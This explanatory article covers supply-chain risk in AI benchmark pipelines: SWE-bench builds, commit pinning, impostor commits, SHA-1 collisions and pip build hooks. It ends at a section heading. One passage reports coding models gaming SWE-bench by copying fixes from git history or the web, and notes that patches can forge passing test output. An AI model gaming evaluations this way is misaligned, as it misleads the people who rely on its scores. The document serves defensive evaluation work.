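# Supply-chain risk in AI evaluation pipelines: pinned commits, build-time code execution and trust in benchmark authors

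## What runs when you run someone else's benchmark

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks and a procedure for scoring a model's answers. Some benchmarks are lists of questions, and running one involves little more than reading a file. Others set practical work, such as fixing a bug in a real program, and whoever runs them has to download software that strangers wrote, install it and execute its tests. A program's supply chain is the people and services that handle its parts before it runs. Supply-chain risk is the danger that one of them passes on harmful code, either deliberately or because an attacker has taken over an account. In AI evaluation, that code can compromise the machine, for example by stealing a password, or corrupt the result by forging a score.

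### One Django task, command by command

SWE-bench dates from 2023 and consists of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each project is stored in a Git repository, a folder of files with a history of changes recorded as commits, which are snapshots of the whole project. Each task pairs a bug report with the commit just before the developers fixed the bug. The model writes its own fix, and the project's test suite, a collection of small programs that check the code's behavior, determines whether the fix counts. To count, a fix must make specified failing tests pass without breaking specified tests that already passed.

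As of late 2026, SWE-bench is no longer used to measure the best models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of 500 tasks (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026), and in July it also retracted its recommendation of a successor, SWE-Bench Pro (Ganhotra, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, 2026). But SWE-bench's design is still common, and it is a good example because its scripts are public. Harbor, a newer evaluation framework, builds on the same parts. Its *Core Concepts* defines a task as an instruction, a container environment and a test script. A container is an isolated environment that has its own files and processes but shares the core of the host machine's operating system.

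Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks on many models, published ready-made containers for SWE-bench and showed the build scripts for one task, `django__django-13371`. Django is a framework for building websites and accounts for 850 of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks. Epoch's engineer picked this task at random from the middle of the Django tasks.

The scripts build an image, the stored file system from which Docker starts a container, in three stages, each on top of the one before. The base stage sets up a Linux system and a Python distribution. The env stage adds the software packages Django depends on. The instance stage adds Django itself in the state the task requires. The 850 Django tasks share 12 env images, but each task has its own instance image.

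| Stage | Command | What fixes the version | Whose code executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | start from `ubuntu:22.04` and add system packages | a release label | the Linux distributor's |
| base | download and run the Miniconda installer | a version number in the file name | the installer's publisher's |
| env | `conda create -n testbed python=3.6 -y` | a release series | the Python distributor's |
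| env | `pip install -r` with a list of dependencies | for many entries only a minimum, such as `asgiref >= 3.3.2` | that of package authors, where a package needs building |
| instance | `git clone` of Django's GitHub repository | nothing | none from Django; Git only copies files |
| instance | `git reset --hard 3a9f192b131f7a9b0fe5783c684b23015fa67cc8` | the commit hash | none from Django |
| instance | `git remote remove origin` | not applicable | none from Django |
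| instance | `python -m pip install -e .` | for Django, the hash above | Django's own installation code |

The reset is the only command here that pins anything by hash. Git computes the 40-digit number from the snapshot and its history, so the reset puts the folder into the same state whenever the operator builds the image. In the last command, `pip` is Python's installer and the dot stands for the current folder. To install the project in that folder, `pip` runs code that the project supplies. Because the reset comes first, that code is identical on every build, but the hash doesn't establish whether it is harmless.

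`git remote remove origin` is a weak safeguard. It deletes the stored address of Django's repository, but the history that `git clone` downloaded stays in the image and takes up 291 of the 330 megabytes that the instance stage adds. Epoch AI's engineer pointed out that a model could search this history for the developers' own fix. In the runs that its *SWE-bench Verified* documents, Epoch therefore deletes all history later than the bug report before a task begins.

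Other tasks run much more code at this stage. For `matplotlib__matplotlib-23913`, a task on a plotting library, the setup script also upgrades the system packages and installs video tools and a large typesetting system before `pip` starts. Those commands come from a settings file in SWE-bench's own code. Whoever writes that file can add any shell command to the build without changing the matplotlib commit hash.

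### From the image to the score

A finished image still needs a harness, the program that sets up tasks, runs the model on them and scores the result. The installation instructions in SWE-bench's *swebench 5.0.2* (2026) are to `git clone` the harness and then run `pip install -e .`. The Django build uses the same two steps, but here the instructions don't specify a commit hash between them. The steps also run on the host, the operator's own machine, instead of in a sandbox, the container or virtual machine meant to confine what runs inside it.

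By default, the harness downloads images from Docker Hub, a public store, and builds them locally only if the operator sets an option. Downloading an image keeps the installation code from running on the operator's machine, since the publisher has already run it elsewhere, but anything that code left in the image still arrives with it. The operator also relies on the publisher to have applied the pinned commit hash, which the build script would apply in a local build. The source code in SWE-bench's *Harness API* contains no step that compares the Django folder in the image with the expected commit.

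In that source code, the harness next starts a container from the image, copies in the patch (the model's repair, as a list of changed lines) and applies it. It then copies in a shell script, `eval.sh`, and runs it inside the container to start the tests. The harness saves the tests' output to a log on the host and reads the log there to work out which tests passed. It gives every container an added Linux privilege, `SYS_ADMIN`, because web browsers in some tasks need it. This includes the containers for Django tasks, which come from a different part of the collection, although the code states no such need for them.

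SWE-bench's harness scores patches that other software has written. Often that software is an agent, a program in which a model issues commands, reads the output and continues. Frameworks differ in where they run the agent. In Inspect, the framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the model's tool calls execute in the main process on the host, while the shell commands they issue go to a sandbox, according to AISI's *Sandboxing*. Harbor supports this arrangement and can also install the agent inside the container. One of its example commands passes the agent the operator's OpenAI API key, which gives access to a paid model account.

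Put together, a run gives outside code seven occasions to execute. The table describes the common arrangement, with SWE-bench's particulars where they matter.

| Moment | Who wrote the code | Host or sandbox | Secrets within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image build | task author; publishers of the base system and installers | build container, on the operator's or the publisher's machine | whatever the builder passes in, such as a token for private downloads |
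| Dependency install | authors of each listed package and of the packages it needs in turn | build container; host if the operator installs by hand | as for the image build; on the host, all the user's files and keys |
| Project install | upstream maintainer | build container; host if the operator installs by hand | as for the dependency install |
| Harness import | harness developers and the authors of the harness's dependencies | host | model API keys, SSH keys, cloud logins, control of Docker |
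| Agent run | the model, acting on the task author's text; the agent's developers | commands in the sandbox; the agent program on either side | the model API key, if the agent runs inside; otherwise what the container holds |
| Test run | upstream maintainer (tests), task author (`eval.sh`), submitter (patch) | sandbox | normally no keys, but the source code and tests, and any network the container can reach |
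| Scoring | harness developers, working on text from the test run | host, in SWE-bench | as for the harness import |

The harness deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Python executes a module's code when another program imports it, so starting the harness also runs code from its dependencies. Release 5.0.2 lists sixteen of them directly, fifteen without any limit on the version. All of this code runs with the operator's own rights, which may be extensive. SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* advises Linux users to add their account to the `docker` group so that Docker works without an administrator's password. A program running under such an account can start a container with the host's entire disk attached, which effectively gives it control of the machine. Inspect Evals' *SWE-bench*, a version of the benchmark for Inspect, suggests keeping the model's API key in a file named `.env`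 in the working directory, where any program running under the same account can read it.

Specifying a sandbox in a configuration file doesn't guarantee that code runs in isolation either. Inspect's `local` sandbox type uses the same file system as the evaluation. AISI's *Sandboxes* reserves it for cases where the whole evaluation already runs inside another sandbox. If an operator selects it on an ordinary laptop, the code in the fifth and sixth rows of the table runs on the host.

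Once the container has finished, the harness only reads text to score the patch, but the patch helped to produce that text. A comment in SWE-bench's grading code acknowledges that a patch can print its own "PASSED" lines. The harness therefore also records the test command's exit status, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded or failed, and discards the result if the status indicates failure but the log shows no failures. Agreement between the log and the exit status is weaker evidence than it appears, because both come from a process in which the submitter's code has been running.

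### Who can change what

The operator is the person or organisation that runs the benchmark on its own machines. Operators decide where the build runs, whether containers can reach the network and which keys the code can access. Most of the code comes from other people, and the commit hash limits what some of them can change far more than it limits others.

The upstream maintainer, here the Django project, controls software that the benchmark downloads, usually without having agreed to be part of it. The project cannot change what is in the benchmark's Django folder, because the commit hash `3a9f192b…` will name the same files whatever the project releases later. Maintainers of Django's dependencies are also upstream maintainers, and they can change what gets installed. Under a rule like `asgiref >= 3.3.2`, a new release can enter the next build of the image without anyone on the benchmark's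 side doing anything.

A task author writes a task's instructions, environment, tests and reference solution. In SWE-bench, the author also chose the commit, and still has considerable control over what runs. The current harness takes the image name and the text of `eval.sh` from the task's row in a dataset, and it normally loads the current version of that dataset from the hosting site Hugging Face. Anyone who can edit that row can therefore change which image the operator downloads and which commands run in it, without changing any commit in Django's repository.

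The image publisher may be yet another party. SWE-bench's images come from Docker Hub, while Epoch AI offers its own set through GitHub under names that end in the tag `latest`. A publisher can replace the contents behind such a name at any time. An operator may also rely on a register maintainer, who keeps a public list of benchmarks that points to code elsewhere. Harbor lists SWE-bench Verified in its register, and the command `harbor run -d swe-bench/swe-bench-verified` fetches and starts it. The maintainer controls which code that name points to, and an operator who types it may never check the address.

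Submitters to SWE-bench supply code that gets run, though they appear to have the least power of anyone involved. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* specifies a line of text with the task's name, the model's name and the patch. The harness applies the patch to the repository, and the patch's code runs when the tests import the changed files. A patch can also alter files unrelated to the bug, including files that the test software loads automatically.

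One organisation often fills several of these roles. SWE-bench's developers maintain the tasks, harness and images, and Epoch AI is both an operator and an image publisher. The distinction still matters, because an attacker who takes over the organisation's Docker Hub account gains the powers of an image publisher but not those of a task author.

### Sameness, origin and safety

People who ask whether a benchmark is "pinned" or "trusted" tend to conflate whether its code is unchanged, whether it comes from the source they expect, and whether it is safe to run.

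The easiest property to establish is that an input stays the same between runs, though this has to be done separately for each input. The commit hash fixes the contents of the Django folder but nothing else in the image. Inspect Evals' default settings pin the SWE-bench dataset to one revision by hash but pull the images by the tag `latest`, so the issue texts are the same on every run while the software in the container may differ.

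Origin concerns which people and accounts the code came from. The build script clones from the Django project's address on GitHub, which is some evidence that Django's developers wrote the code. The hash identifies the content but doesn't prove who wrote it. Sameness doesn't guarantee origin either, since a stranger's account could supply an exact copy of Django.

Unchanged code from the expected person can still be unsafe. A setup script that has copied the operator's keys since its first day has the same hash on every run. If a maintainer turns malicious, the harmful release still comes from the person the operator expected. Keeping code the same can also conflict with keeping it safe. When a dependency releases a security fix, an operator who insists on the old version keeps the vulnerability.

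In the Django case, most operators have not read the installation code at commit `3a9f192b…`. They trust it because Django is widely used and has many developers who would probably have noticed anything wrong. This inference is reasonable for twelve famous projects, though it does not cover the harness or the images. It is much weaker for the newer collections assembled automatically from thousands of repositories, where an operator will not have heard of most of the maintainers.

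## Pinning a repository to a commit and checking the pin

The build script for the Django task identifies its source by the commit hash `3a9f192b131f7a9b0fe5783c684b23015fa67cc8`. The data Git uses to compute that hash determines what an operator can conclude from it.

### How Git computes a commit hash

Git stores files, folders and commits as objects and names each object by its hash, a fixed-length number computed from the object's bytes. Git usually uses SHA-1, which produces a 160-bit hash, written as 40 hexadecimal digits.

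For a file, Git puts a short header in front of the contents (the word `blob`, the length in bytes and a zero byte) and hashes the whole. Changing a single character gives an unrelated number:

```
$ echo 'version 1' | git hash-object --stdin
83baae61804e65cc73a7201a7252750c76066a30
$ echo 'version 2' | git hash-object --stdin
1f7a7a472abf3dd9643fd615f6da379c4acb3e3a
```

A folder becomes a tree, which is a list of the items in it, each with its name, its type and its hash. A subfolder appears in the list under the hash of its own tree, so the hash of the top folder depends on every file below it. The commit itself is a few lines of text, which Git hashes in the same way:

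```
tree <hash of the top folder>
parent <hash of the previous commit>
author <name, email address, time>
committer <name, email address, time>

<message>
```

Changing one character in Django's `setup.py` changes the file's hash. That changes the tree that lists the file, and so the commit's `tree` line and the commit hash. Every later commit contains its predecessor's hash in a `parent` line, so those hashes change too. Rewording an old commit message also changes the hash of every commit after it.

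The text of a commit doesn't include the repository's address or the name of any branch or tag, so the hash identifies a snapshot but not where it came from. The text does include the author's name and email address, but these come from the settings of whoever made the commit, and Git doesn't verify them.

Git recomputes the hash of each object it downloads, so a server can't substitute other files for commit `3a9f192b…` unless someone has broken SHA-1. Git doesn't check a zip file downloaded from the project's web page or the Django folder in a prebuilt image this way. Running `git rev-parse HEAD` in that folder prints the commit hash recorded in its Git metadata, but the image publisher could have edited both the metadata and the files.

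### What a pin stops

Branches and tags are pointers to commits, and anyone with write access to a repository can move them. A branch moves with every new commit. A tag such as `v1.0` usually stays where it is, so many people assume it can't move. A build that checks out a tag gets whichever commit the tag points to at the time. If the build uses a full commit hash instead, it gets the same files every time or fails with an error.

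Pinning to a commit protects the operator even if an attacker later steals a maintainer's password. The attacker can publish new commits and move every tag, but a pinned build still downloads the same files. Pinning also helps if someone else takes over the repository's address. When a GitHub account changes its name, a stranger can often register the old name and create a repository at the old address. Pinned builds then get the original files if the stranger uploads the original commits, and fail otherwise. Cohen and Troper, in *15 Hours of Open-Sourced Hell*, list both account and repository takeovers among the risks that a pin covers.

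The best-documented test of pinning so far happened on GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated jobs, called workflows. An action is a ready-made step that a workflow downloads from someone else's repository, and over 23,000 repositories used the action `tj-actions/changed-files`. On March 14, 2025, at 16:57 UTC, an attacker with a stolen access token pointed the action's version tags at one malicious commit, `0e58ed8`. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, put the number of tags at 361. Workflows that requested an old version by its tag now ran the attacker's code, which searched the machine's memory for passwords and access keys and printed them in the job's log. If the repository was public, anyone could read that log. Sharma (2025), whose company discovered the attack, reports in *Harden-Runner detection* that GitHub removed the action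 the next day and restored it with clean tags eight hours later.

| What the workflow named | During the attack | After the cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| a tag, such as `v35` | ran the malicious commit | ran clean code again |
| a full hash chosen before March 14 | ran the same code as before | no change |
| a full hash copied from a tag during the attack | ran the malicious commit | still named the malicious commit |

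Most users were in the first row. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked secrets, collected some 85,000 changes to workflow files from the previous six months that mentioned the action, and only 30% of them named it by commit hash. Leaks were much rarer than this would suggest, because few projects ran a job during the attack. GitGuardian found 1,104 workflow runs in that period, 276 of which showed signs of exploitation. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports that the security company Endor Labs counted 5,416 repositories that referenced the action, 614 that ran it during the attack and 218 that leaked secrets.

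These numbers don't measure how much pinning helped. According to Endor Labs, some of the 614 had used a hash, while others had run the action before the attacker moved the tags. SC Media credited good practice for all the repositories that escaped, which goes further than Endor Labs did. Pinning to a hash does protect against this kind of attack, though, because moving a tag cannot affect a workflow that doesn't use one.

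The attacker had also obtained the access token through a moved tag. Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* traces the theft to March 11, when the attacker pointed the `v1` tag of another action, `reviewdog/action-setup`, at malicious code for less than two hours. A tj-actions workflow loaded an action that itself loaded `reviewdog/action-setup`, and the token leaked. Even if the tj-actions developers had pinned the action their workflow loaded, the tag inside that action could still have moved. GitHub (2026) has announced a lock file for workflows that will record a commit hash for every action, including those that other actions load.

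A benchmark script that runs `git clone --branch v1.0` is in the same position as a workflow that named `v35`.

### Code that was malicious when pinned

Anyone who copied the malicious hash from a tag on March 14 pinned the malicious commit. This could happen automatically. The maintainer of Renovate, a bot that proposes dependency updates, recalled in *Tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action Compromised* that the bot began proposing updates to the compromised action. Once GitHub had restored the tags, people who used them were safe without doing anything, but the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), told those who had pinned the malicious commit to change their workflows immediately.

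No calculation on the hash can reveal this problem, so someone has to look at the commit it identifies. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* suggests checking that the dates of the commit, tag and release agree and that the history looks plausible. Dates are weak evidence, though, because whoever makes a commit can set its date freely. For projects with dozens of unpinned actions, *Don't become the next Trivy* advises pinning first and checking afterwards, because many teams would never start if they had to verify every hash. That is sensible for a team whose jobs already run this code every day. An operator about to run an unfamiliar benchmark for the first time has not yet run any of its code, and can check before pinning.

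Waiting before adopting a new release also helps, because other people may find the problem first. According to GitHub, its update bot Dependabot has by default waited since July 2026 until a release is three days old before proposing it. The delay helps less when an attacker moves an old tag, as in the tj-actions case, because the release is already old enough to be proposed.

### Impostor commits

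A commit hash doesn't identify the repository it came from, so a pin that looks correct can lead to a stranger's code. On GitHub, anyone can make their own copy of a repository, called a fork, and add commits to it. GitHub stores the commits of the original and all its forks together. In September 2022, Chainguard, a supply-chain security company, found that GitHub Actions would therefore accept the address of a well-known repository combined with the hash of a commit that existed only in a fork. Chainguard called these "imposter commits". The project's maintainers don't have to approve such a commit and may not know about it. GitHub's website shows a warning above it, but Chainguard found no equivalent on the command line.

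Python's installer, `pip`, behaves in the same way. unicrons.cloud's *SHA Pinning Is Not Enough* describes a test with a small package and two forks of it. When told to install from the original repository's address with the hash of a commit from one fork, `pip` installed the fork's code. Poetry, another Python tool, refused the same hash because it only considers commits that the original repository advertises under some name. This gave little protection, since GitHub also advertises the commits in pull requests, the proposals that outsiders send to a project. Poetry installed a commit from the second fork, whose owner had opened a pull request.

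Whether a benchmark's script can pick up an impostor commit depends on how it fetches the code. The Django build clones the repository and then resets to the hash. A normal clone only downloads commits that belong to the original repository's branches and tags, so a reset to an impostor commit would fail. Some scripts save time by fetching a single commit with `git fetch --depth 1 origin <hash>`, and GitHub will return that commit even if it exists only in a fork.

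In March 2026, attackers who had compromised the security scanner Trivy hid part of their code in an impostor commit, and an argument about pinning followed. They forged the commit in the name of a well-known software executive, but ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* shows that it had no valid signature. BoostSecurity Labs' *20 Days Later* describes a second forged commit, which inserted the malicious hash into Trivy's release workflow and had a commit message about correct pinning.

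Vaines (2026), in *The Comforting Lie Of SHA Pinning*, reproduced the trick with a harmless action. A pull request changed only the hash in a workflow and kept the repository's name, and GitHub ran the fork's code. Vaines concluded that hashes are worse than tags, because a tag at least belongs to one repository and a person can read it.

Commenters on the forum Lobsters, where rrampage posted *The Comforting Lie Of SHA Pinning*, disagreed with it, and they had the better argument. An impostor commit only works if the victim accepts a bad hash, whereas a moved tag harms people who have done nothing. Several tools can detect impostor commits. One commenter pointed out that the Trivy attackers had used the impostor commit only to conceal their code, and had then moved a number of tags, which is what pinning protects against. Another suggested that GitHub accept a tag and a hash together and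 refuse to run if they don't match. GitHub's list of changes up to July 2026 doesn't include this or any other measure that would stop fork commits from resolving.

Commenters also advised never accepting a new hash from a third party. Benchmark operators can't easily follow that rule, because the hashes usually come from the task author, in a dataset with hundreds or thousands of rows. Operators therefore have to check whether each commit belongs to the expected project.

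StepSecurity's *Triaging Action Uses Imposter Commit* describes such a check. It queries GitHub to see whether the commit is in the main branch's history, then checks every other branch, and raises an alarm if none contains it. Some alarms are false because certain projects create a branch for each release and delete it afterwards, leaving only the tag. zizmor, a program that audits workflow files, first looks for a tag or branch that points directly at the hash, and accepts the commit if it finds one.

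A tag is weaker evidence than a branch. Sharma reports that the attacker created the malicious tj-actions commit outside the repository, and Renovate's maintainer also remembered that it belonged to no branch. Unit 42, however, describes an automatic merge. If Sharma and the maintainer are right, a check that accepted tags would have approved the commit throughout the attack, because hundreds of tags pointed to it. When only a tag contains the commit, the operator should compare the code with the previous release before trusting it.

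### Short hashes, separate downloads and missing commits

GitHub's pages often shorten a hash to its first seven digits, and people copy these into scripts. Seven hexadecimal digits are 28 bits, so an attacker needs about 268 million tries on average (2²⁸) to make a commit that starts with the same seven. Each try means making a trivial change, such as a word in the commit message, and hashing again. A modern graphics card computes billions of SHA-1 hashes per second. Git reports an error if it finds two matching commits, but it gives no warning in a copy that contains only the attacker's commit. Git also looks for a branch or tag with the given name before it tries the digits as a shortened hash, so someone with write access can create a tag called `3a9f192` instead of searching for a matching hash. GitHub no longer accepts short hashes for actions, and it lets administrators block any workflow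 that uses an action without a full hash.

Git normally treats a full 40-digit hexadecimal string as a hash. A Lobsters commenter noted that GitHub rejects branches and tags whose names look like full hashes, although Git itself allows them. On another host, running `git rev-parse HEAD` after the checkout and comparing the result with the pin shows whether the right commit was checked out.

Some repositories include others as submodules. The outer repository's tree contains each submodule's commit hash, and a settings file gives its address. Pinning the outer repository therefore pins its submodules too, but Git downloads them separately, and a submodule's commit can also be an impostor. A more common problem arises when someone clones a repository with its submodules and then runs `git reset --hard` to move to the pinned commit. This changes the outer files but leaves the submodules at the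 newer version. Running `git submodule update --init --recursive` afterwards corrects this. Adding `--remote` undoes the pin, because Git then takes the newest commit from the submodule's branch.

Git Large File Storage, an extension for datasets and other big files, keeps only a small text file in the repository, which records the real file's size and SHA-256 hash. The extension downloads the real file from a separate server and checks it against that hash. The commit hash therefore covers the real file indirectly, but it does not protect data that a setup script downloads from an ordinary web address.

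A pin also can't keep a commit available. Maintainers delete repositories and rewrite histories, and hosts remove material. When Unit 42 looked for four commits that the tj-actions attackers had referred to, all four were gone. During the hours when GitHub had removed the action, even a workflow with a valid pin could not download it. Operators can avoid this by keeping their own copy, for instance with `git clone --mirror`. They don't need to trust whoever stores it, because the same hash verifies the copy. If the commit is already missing and the task author suggests another, the replacement needs the same checks as the original.

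### What SHA-1's weakness allows

Everything so far assumes that two different contents never have the same hash. Researchers have shown that someone can deliberately create two different contents with the same SHA-1 hash, but this helps some attackers much more than others.

An outsider who wants to replace an existing, honest commit needs a second preimage, meaning different content that matches a hash already in use. Finding one by trial and error would take around 2¹⁶⁰ attempts, and nobody has published a practical shortcut. A malicious author can prepare a harmless version and a harmful one together, and so needs only a collision, meaning two versions with the same hash. Any matching pair will do, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of attempts, so even trial and error would need only about 2⁸⁰ attempts. GitHub's guidance, which *Unpinned Actions Full Length Commit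 SHA* reproduces, states that a bad actor would need a SHA-1 collision to add a backdoor behind a pin, but an outsider would need a second preimage, which is far harder to find.

Known attacks find SHA-1 collisions much faster than trial and error. Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues published the first collision in *The first collision for full SHA-1* (2017), after a computation equivalent to 6,500 years on one processor and 110 years on one graphics card. In *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020), Leurent and Peyrin estimated that renting graphics cards to produce a collision would cost $11,000 if the two files begin identically, and $45,000 if the attacker chooses a different beginning for each. They carried out the second kind of attack on 900 graphics cards over two months, at a cost of about $75,000.

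An author could use a collision to show reviewers a harmless file, wait until operators had pinned the commit, and then serve a harmful file with the same hash. The two colliding files from 2017 wouldn't work for this because Git adds a header to each file before hashing it, which gives them different hashes. The author would have to pay to compute a new pair. Both new files would contain a stretch of seemingly random bytes, which a reviewer would notice in source code, though perhaps not in an image or a binary test file.

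Since version 2.13, released in 2017, Git has computed SHA-1 with a modified implementation that recognizes the patterns known collision attacks leave in data, and stops with an error when it finds them. Tools that read Git repositories with an ordinary SHA-1 library lack this defence, and a new kind of attack might get past it.

The permanent solution is to replace SHA-1 with SHA-256, but progress is slow. Git can already create SHA-256 repositories, and the Git project plans to make them the default in version 3.0, which has no release date. As of September 2026 the default was still SHA-1, according to DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the horizon*. Hosting services are one reason for the delay. In *When should we release Git 3.0?*, Michal (2025) reported that GitHub rejected SHA-256 repositories, while Gitea, a self-hosted Git service, accepted them, and Taylor pointed out that hosts may have to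 convert large databases with space for only 40 digits per hash. In the same source, carlson (2025) explained that the new default would not change existing repositories. The projects in today's benchmarks will therefore keep their SHA-1 pins.

Operators who want more certainty can record a SHA-256 hash of the files next to the commit hash. *Community tools bring lockfile support to GitHub Actions* (2025) describes tools that do this for actions, but they check the files only after GitHub has downloaded them. Hash collisions are unlikely to matter for most benchmarks, because a malicious author can more easily put harmful code in a repository that few people read.

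### Later history in a pinned clone

A pin fixes the files that Git places in the working folder, but the clone still contains the project's later history, including the developers' fixes, as in the Django image. Epoch AI's engineer said a model might reach these fixes by checking out a later version tag or by using Git's repair command to list commits that no branch contains.

At the time, the engineer thought this was unlikely to be a problem with current models, but it then happened with IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by running `git log` and copying the fix from the history. Its true score isn't necessarily a quarter lower, because it might have solved some of those tasks without copying. Product Hunt's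 *IQuest Coder* lists 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

Other benchmarks with the same design had the same leak. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes it in SWE-Bench Pro and a Multi-SWE benchmark. Cursor, which makes a code editor, found that the model Opus 4.8 Max searched the history for the fix in 9% of the trajectories (records of what an agent did on a task).

The repair is to keep the pinned commit and its ancestors and delete everything else. Superconductor added such a step before its agents start work. In a disposable copy of the repository, these commands do it:

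```
git checkout --detach <hash>
git remote remove origin
git for-each-ref --format='delete %(refname)' | git update-ref --stdin
git reflog expire --expire=now --all
git gc --prune=now
```

The first two lines select the pinned commit and remove the link to the original repository along with its branches. The third deletes the remaining branches and tags. The fourth empties Git's log of recent positions, which would otherwise protect the later commits from deletion. The last erases every object that the pinned commit doesn't need. A task author who knows the hash of the developers' fix can test the result by running `git cat-file -e <hash of the fix>`, which should now fail.

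Cleaning the history closes only one route to the answer. The same model found the fix on the public web in 57% of the trajectories Cursor examined. Twelve of the 49 contaminated solutions that Superconductor identified involved GitHub's command-line tool or search. Epoch AI blocks network access during its runs to close these routes too.

### Checking a pin before using it

An operator can run the checks in a fresh clone before installing anything. `NEW` is the full hash to check, and `OLD` is the one in use until now.

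```
git clone https://github.com/OWNER/PROJECT.git
cd PROJECT
git branch -r --contains NEW
git tag --contains NEW
git verify-commit NEW
git diff OLD NEW
git checkout --detach NEW
git rev-parse HEAD
```

None of these commands runs the project's own code, but GitHub recently announced fixes for six Git vulnerabilities, some of which affect cloning, so it is worth updating Git first.

1. **Use the full hash.** Replace any branch, tag or shortened hash in the benchmark's settings with all 40 digits. The owner and project in the address should be the ones the benchmark claims to use, which the operator can confirm from the project's own website.

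2. **Find the commit in the upstream project.** The `git branch` command should list at least one branch. If only `git tag` gives a result, the project may have deleted a release branch, or someone may have moved the tag. An error that the commit doesn't exist means that it comes from a fork or has disappeared, and in either case the operator should not fetch it by hash to get around the error.

3. **Check the signature, if there is one.** A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the commit, so the operator needs to know from another source whose key to expect. Chainguard warned that GitHub signs commits made through its website with a single key of its own, including those made in forks. A "Verified" label on such a commit doesn't show that the project accepted it. Many honest projects don't sign their commits, and a missing signature is suspicious mainly where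 earlier commits had one. The real Renovate bot signs its work, for example, and the forged tj-actions commit in its name was unsigned.

4. **Read the difference whenever the pin changes.** The `git diff` command prints every line that differs between the old and new versions. A comment such as `# v6.0.2` beside a hash is no substitute, because anyone can write it and no program checks it. When there is no old pin, the operator has to review the code as a whole. A large difference in a supposedly minor update is a reason to keep the old pin until someone can explain it.

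5. **Confirm what Git checked out.** The last command should print exactly the hash in the settings. If the project has submodules, they need the same checks at their own addresses before `git submodule update --init --recursive` brings them to the versions that the pinned commit specifies.

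## What installing from source executes

In the Django build, `python -m pip install -e .` is the first command that runs the project's own code.

Python packages come in two forms. A wheel is an archive of finished files, which `pip` unpacks into the folder where Python keeps installed packages. A source distribution holds source code, and `pip` has to build a wheel from it before installing, as it does with a Git checkout. `pip` can't build the wheel itself, so it runs a build backend, a program that each project names for this job. The option `-e` requests an editable install, which links Python to the source folder instead of copying the code. SWE-bench's tasks rely on this link because the model's patch changes files in the folder after the install.

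### One install, step by step

The current procedure comes from three standards documents known as PEPs, or Python Enhancement Proposals. PEP 518 introduced `pyproject.toml`, a settings file in which a project lists the packages that its build needs. Smith and Kluyver (2015), in *PEP 517*, defined the functions, called hooks, through which an installer operates a backend. Holth and Bidoul (2021), in *PEP 660*, added three hooks for editable installs. A project that uses setuptools, the oldest of the common backends, typically has these lines in the file:

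```
[build-system]
requires = ["setuptools >= 64"]
build-backend = "setuptools.build_meta"
```

`pip` reads these lines as text, without running any code. If a project has a `setup.py` file but no such lines, `pip` assumes that the project uses setuptools, according to pip's *Build System Interface*. `pip` then follows the steps below, where the package index is normally PyPI, the public repository of Python packages.

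| What `pip` prints | What happens | Whose code can run | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Obtaining file:///…` | `pip` reads `pyproject.toml` and creates a temporary build environment | only `pip`'s own | not needed |
| `Installing build dependencies` | `pip` installs the packages listed in `requires` | that of package authors, where a package exists only as source | `pip` queries the index |
| `Checking if build backend supports build_editable` | `pip` imports the backend | the backend's | open |
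| `Getting requirements to build editable` | `pip` calls `get_requires_for_build_editable` and installs whatever it asks for | the backend's and, with setuptools, the project's `setup.py` | open; `pip` may query the index again |
| `Preparing editable metadata` | `pip` calls `prepare_metadata_for_build_editable` to learn the project's name, version and dependencies | the backend's and `setup.py` | open |
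| `Collecting …` | `pip` chooses and downloads the dependencies | that of package authors, where a dependency exists only as source | `pip` queries the index |
| `Building editable for …` | `pip` calls `build_editable`, which produces a wheel | the backend's, `setup.py`, and any compiler or script they start | open |
| `Installing collected packages` | `pip` unpacks the wheels | only `pip`'s own | not needed |

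"Open" means `pip` does nothing to stop the code from connecting to any address. All of this code runs under the account that started `pip`, so it can read whatever that account can read. It also inherits the account's environment variables, where operators often keep API keys. On a laptop, the account is the operator's own. In a container build, it is usually root, which has administrator rights only inside the container. `pip` doesn't give up administrator rights before it starts a build, which is one reason Knechtel (2025), in *Python packaging*, advises never running `pip` with `sudo`.

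If a build dependency is available only as source, `pip` must first build it with that package's own backend. An entry in `requires` can also be a Git address. pip's documentation gives the example `setuptools @ git+https://github.com/pypa/setuptools.git@main`, which fetches whatever the `main` branch contains at the time. Pinning the project's commit therefore doesn't pin the setuptools code that `pip` downloads.

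Every time `pip` sets up a build environment, it checks the index for the newest permitted versions, even if the operator already has suitable packages, as one of its maintainers explains in *What's new in pip 25.2* (2025). If the operator disconnects the machine before an install, `pip` will therefore usually fail at this point, before any of the project's code has run.

Each hook runs in a new process that starts in the project's top folder. Smith and Kluyver wanted backends to be able to change process-wide settings without affecting the installer. They also prohibited hooks from reading keyboard input, so a hook can't ask the operator for permission. `pip` normally hides what the hooks print unless a build fails or the operator passes `-v`.

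The wheel from `build_editable` contains a link to the source folder instead of the code. `pip` unpacks it, records the folder's location in a file called `direct_url.json` and discards the wheel. Holth and Bidoul ruled out caching it, so every `pip install -e .` runs the project's code again. `pip` does cache the wheels it builds from ordinary source distributions, so a second install of the same version may run nothing. Running `pip cache purge` before testing what an install executes prevents this.

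Unpacking a wheel doesn't run its code, but some files in it, such as `.pth` files, can run code the next time Python starts.

### A setup.py that records its own execution

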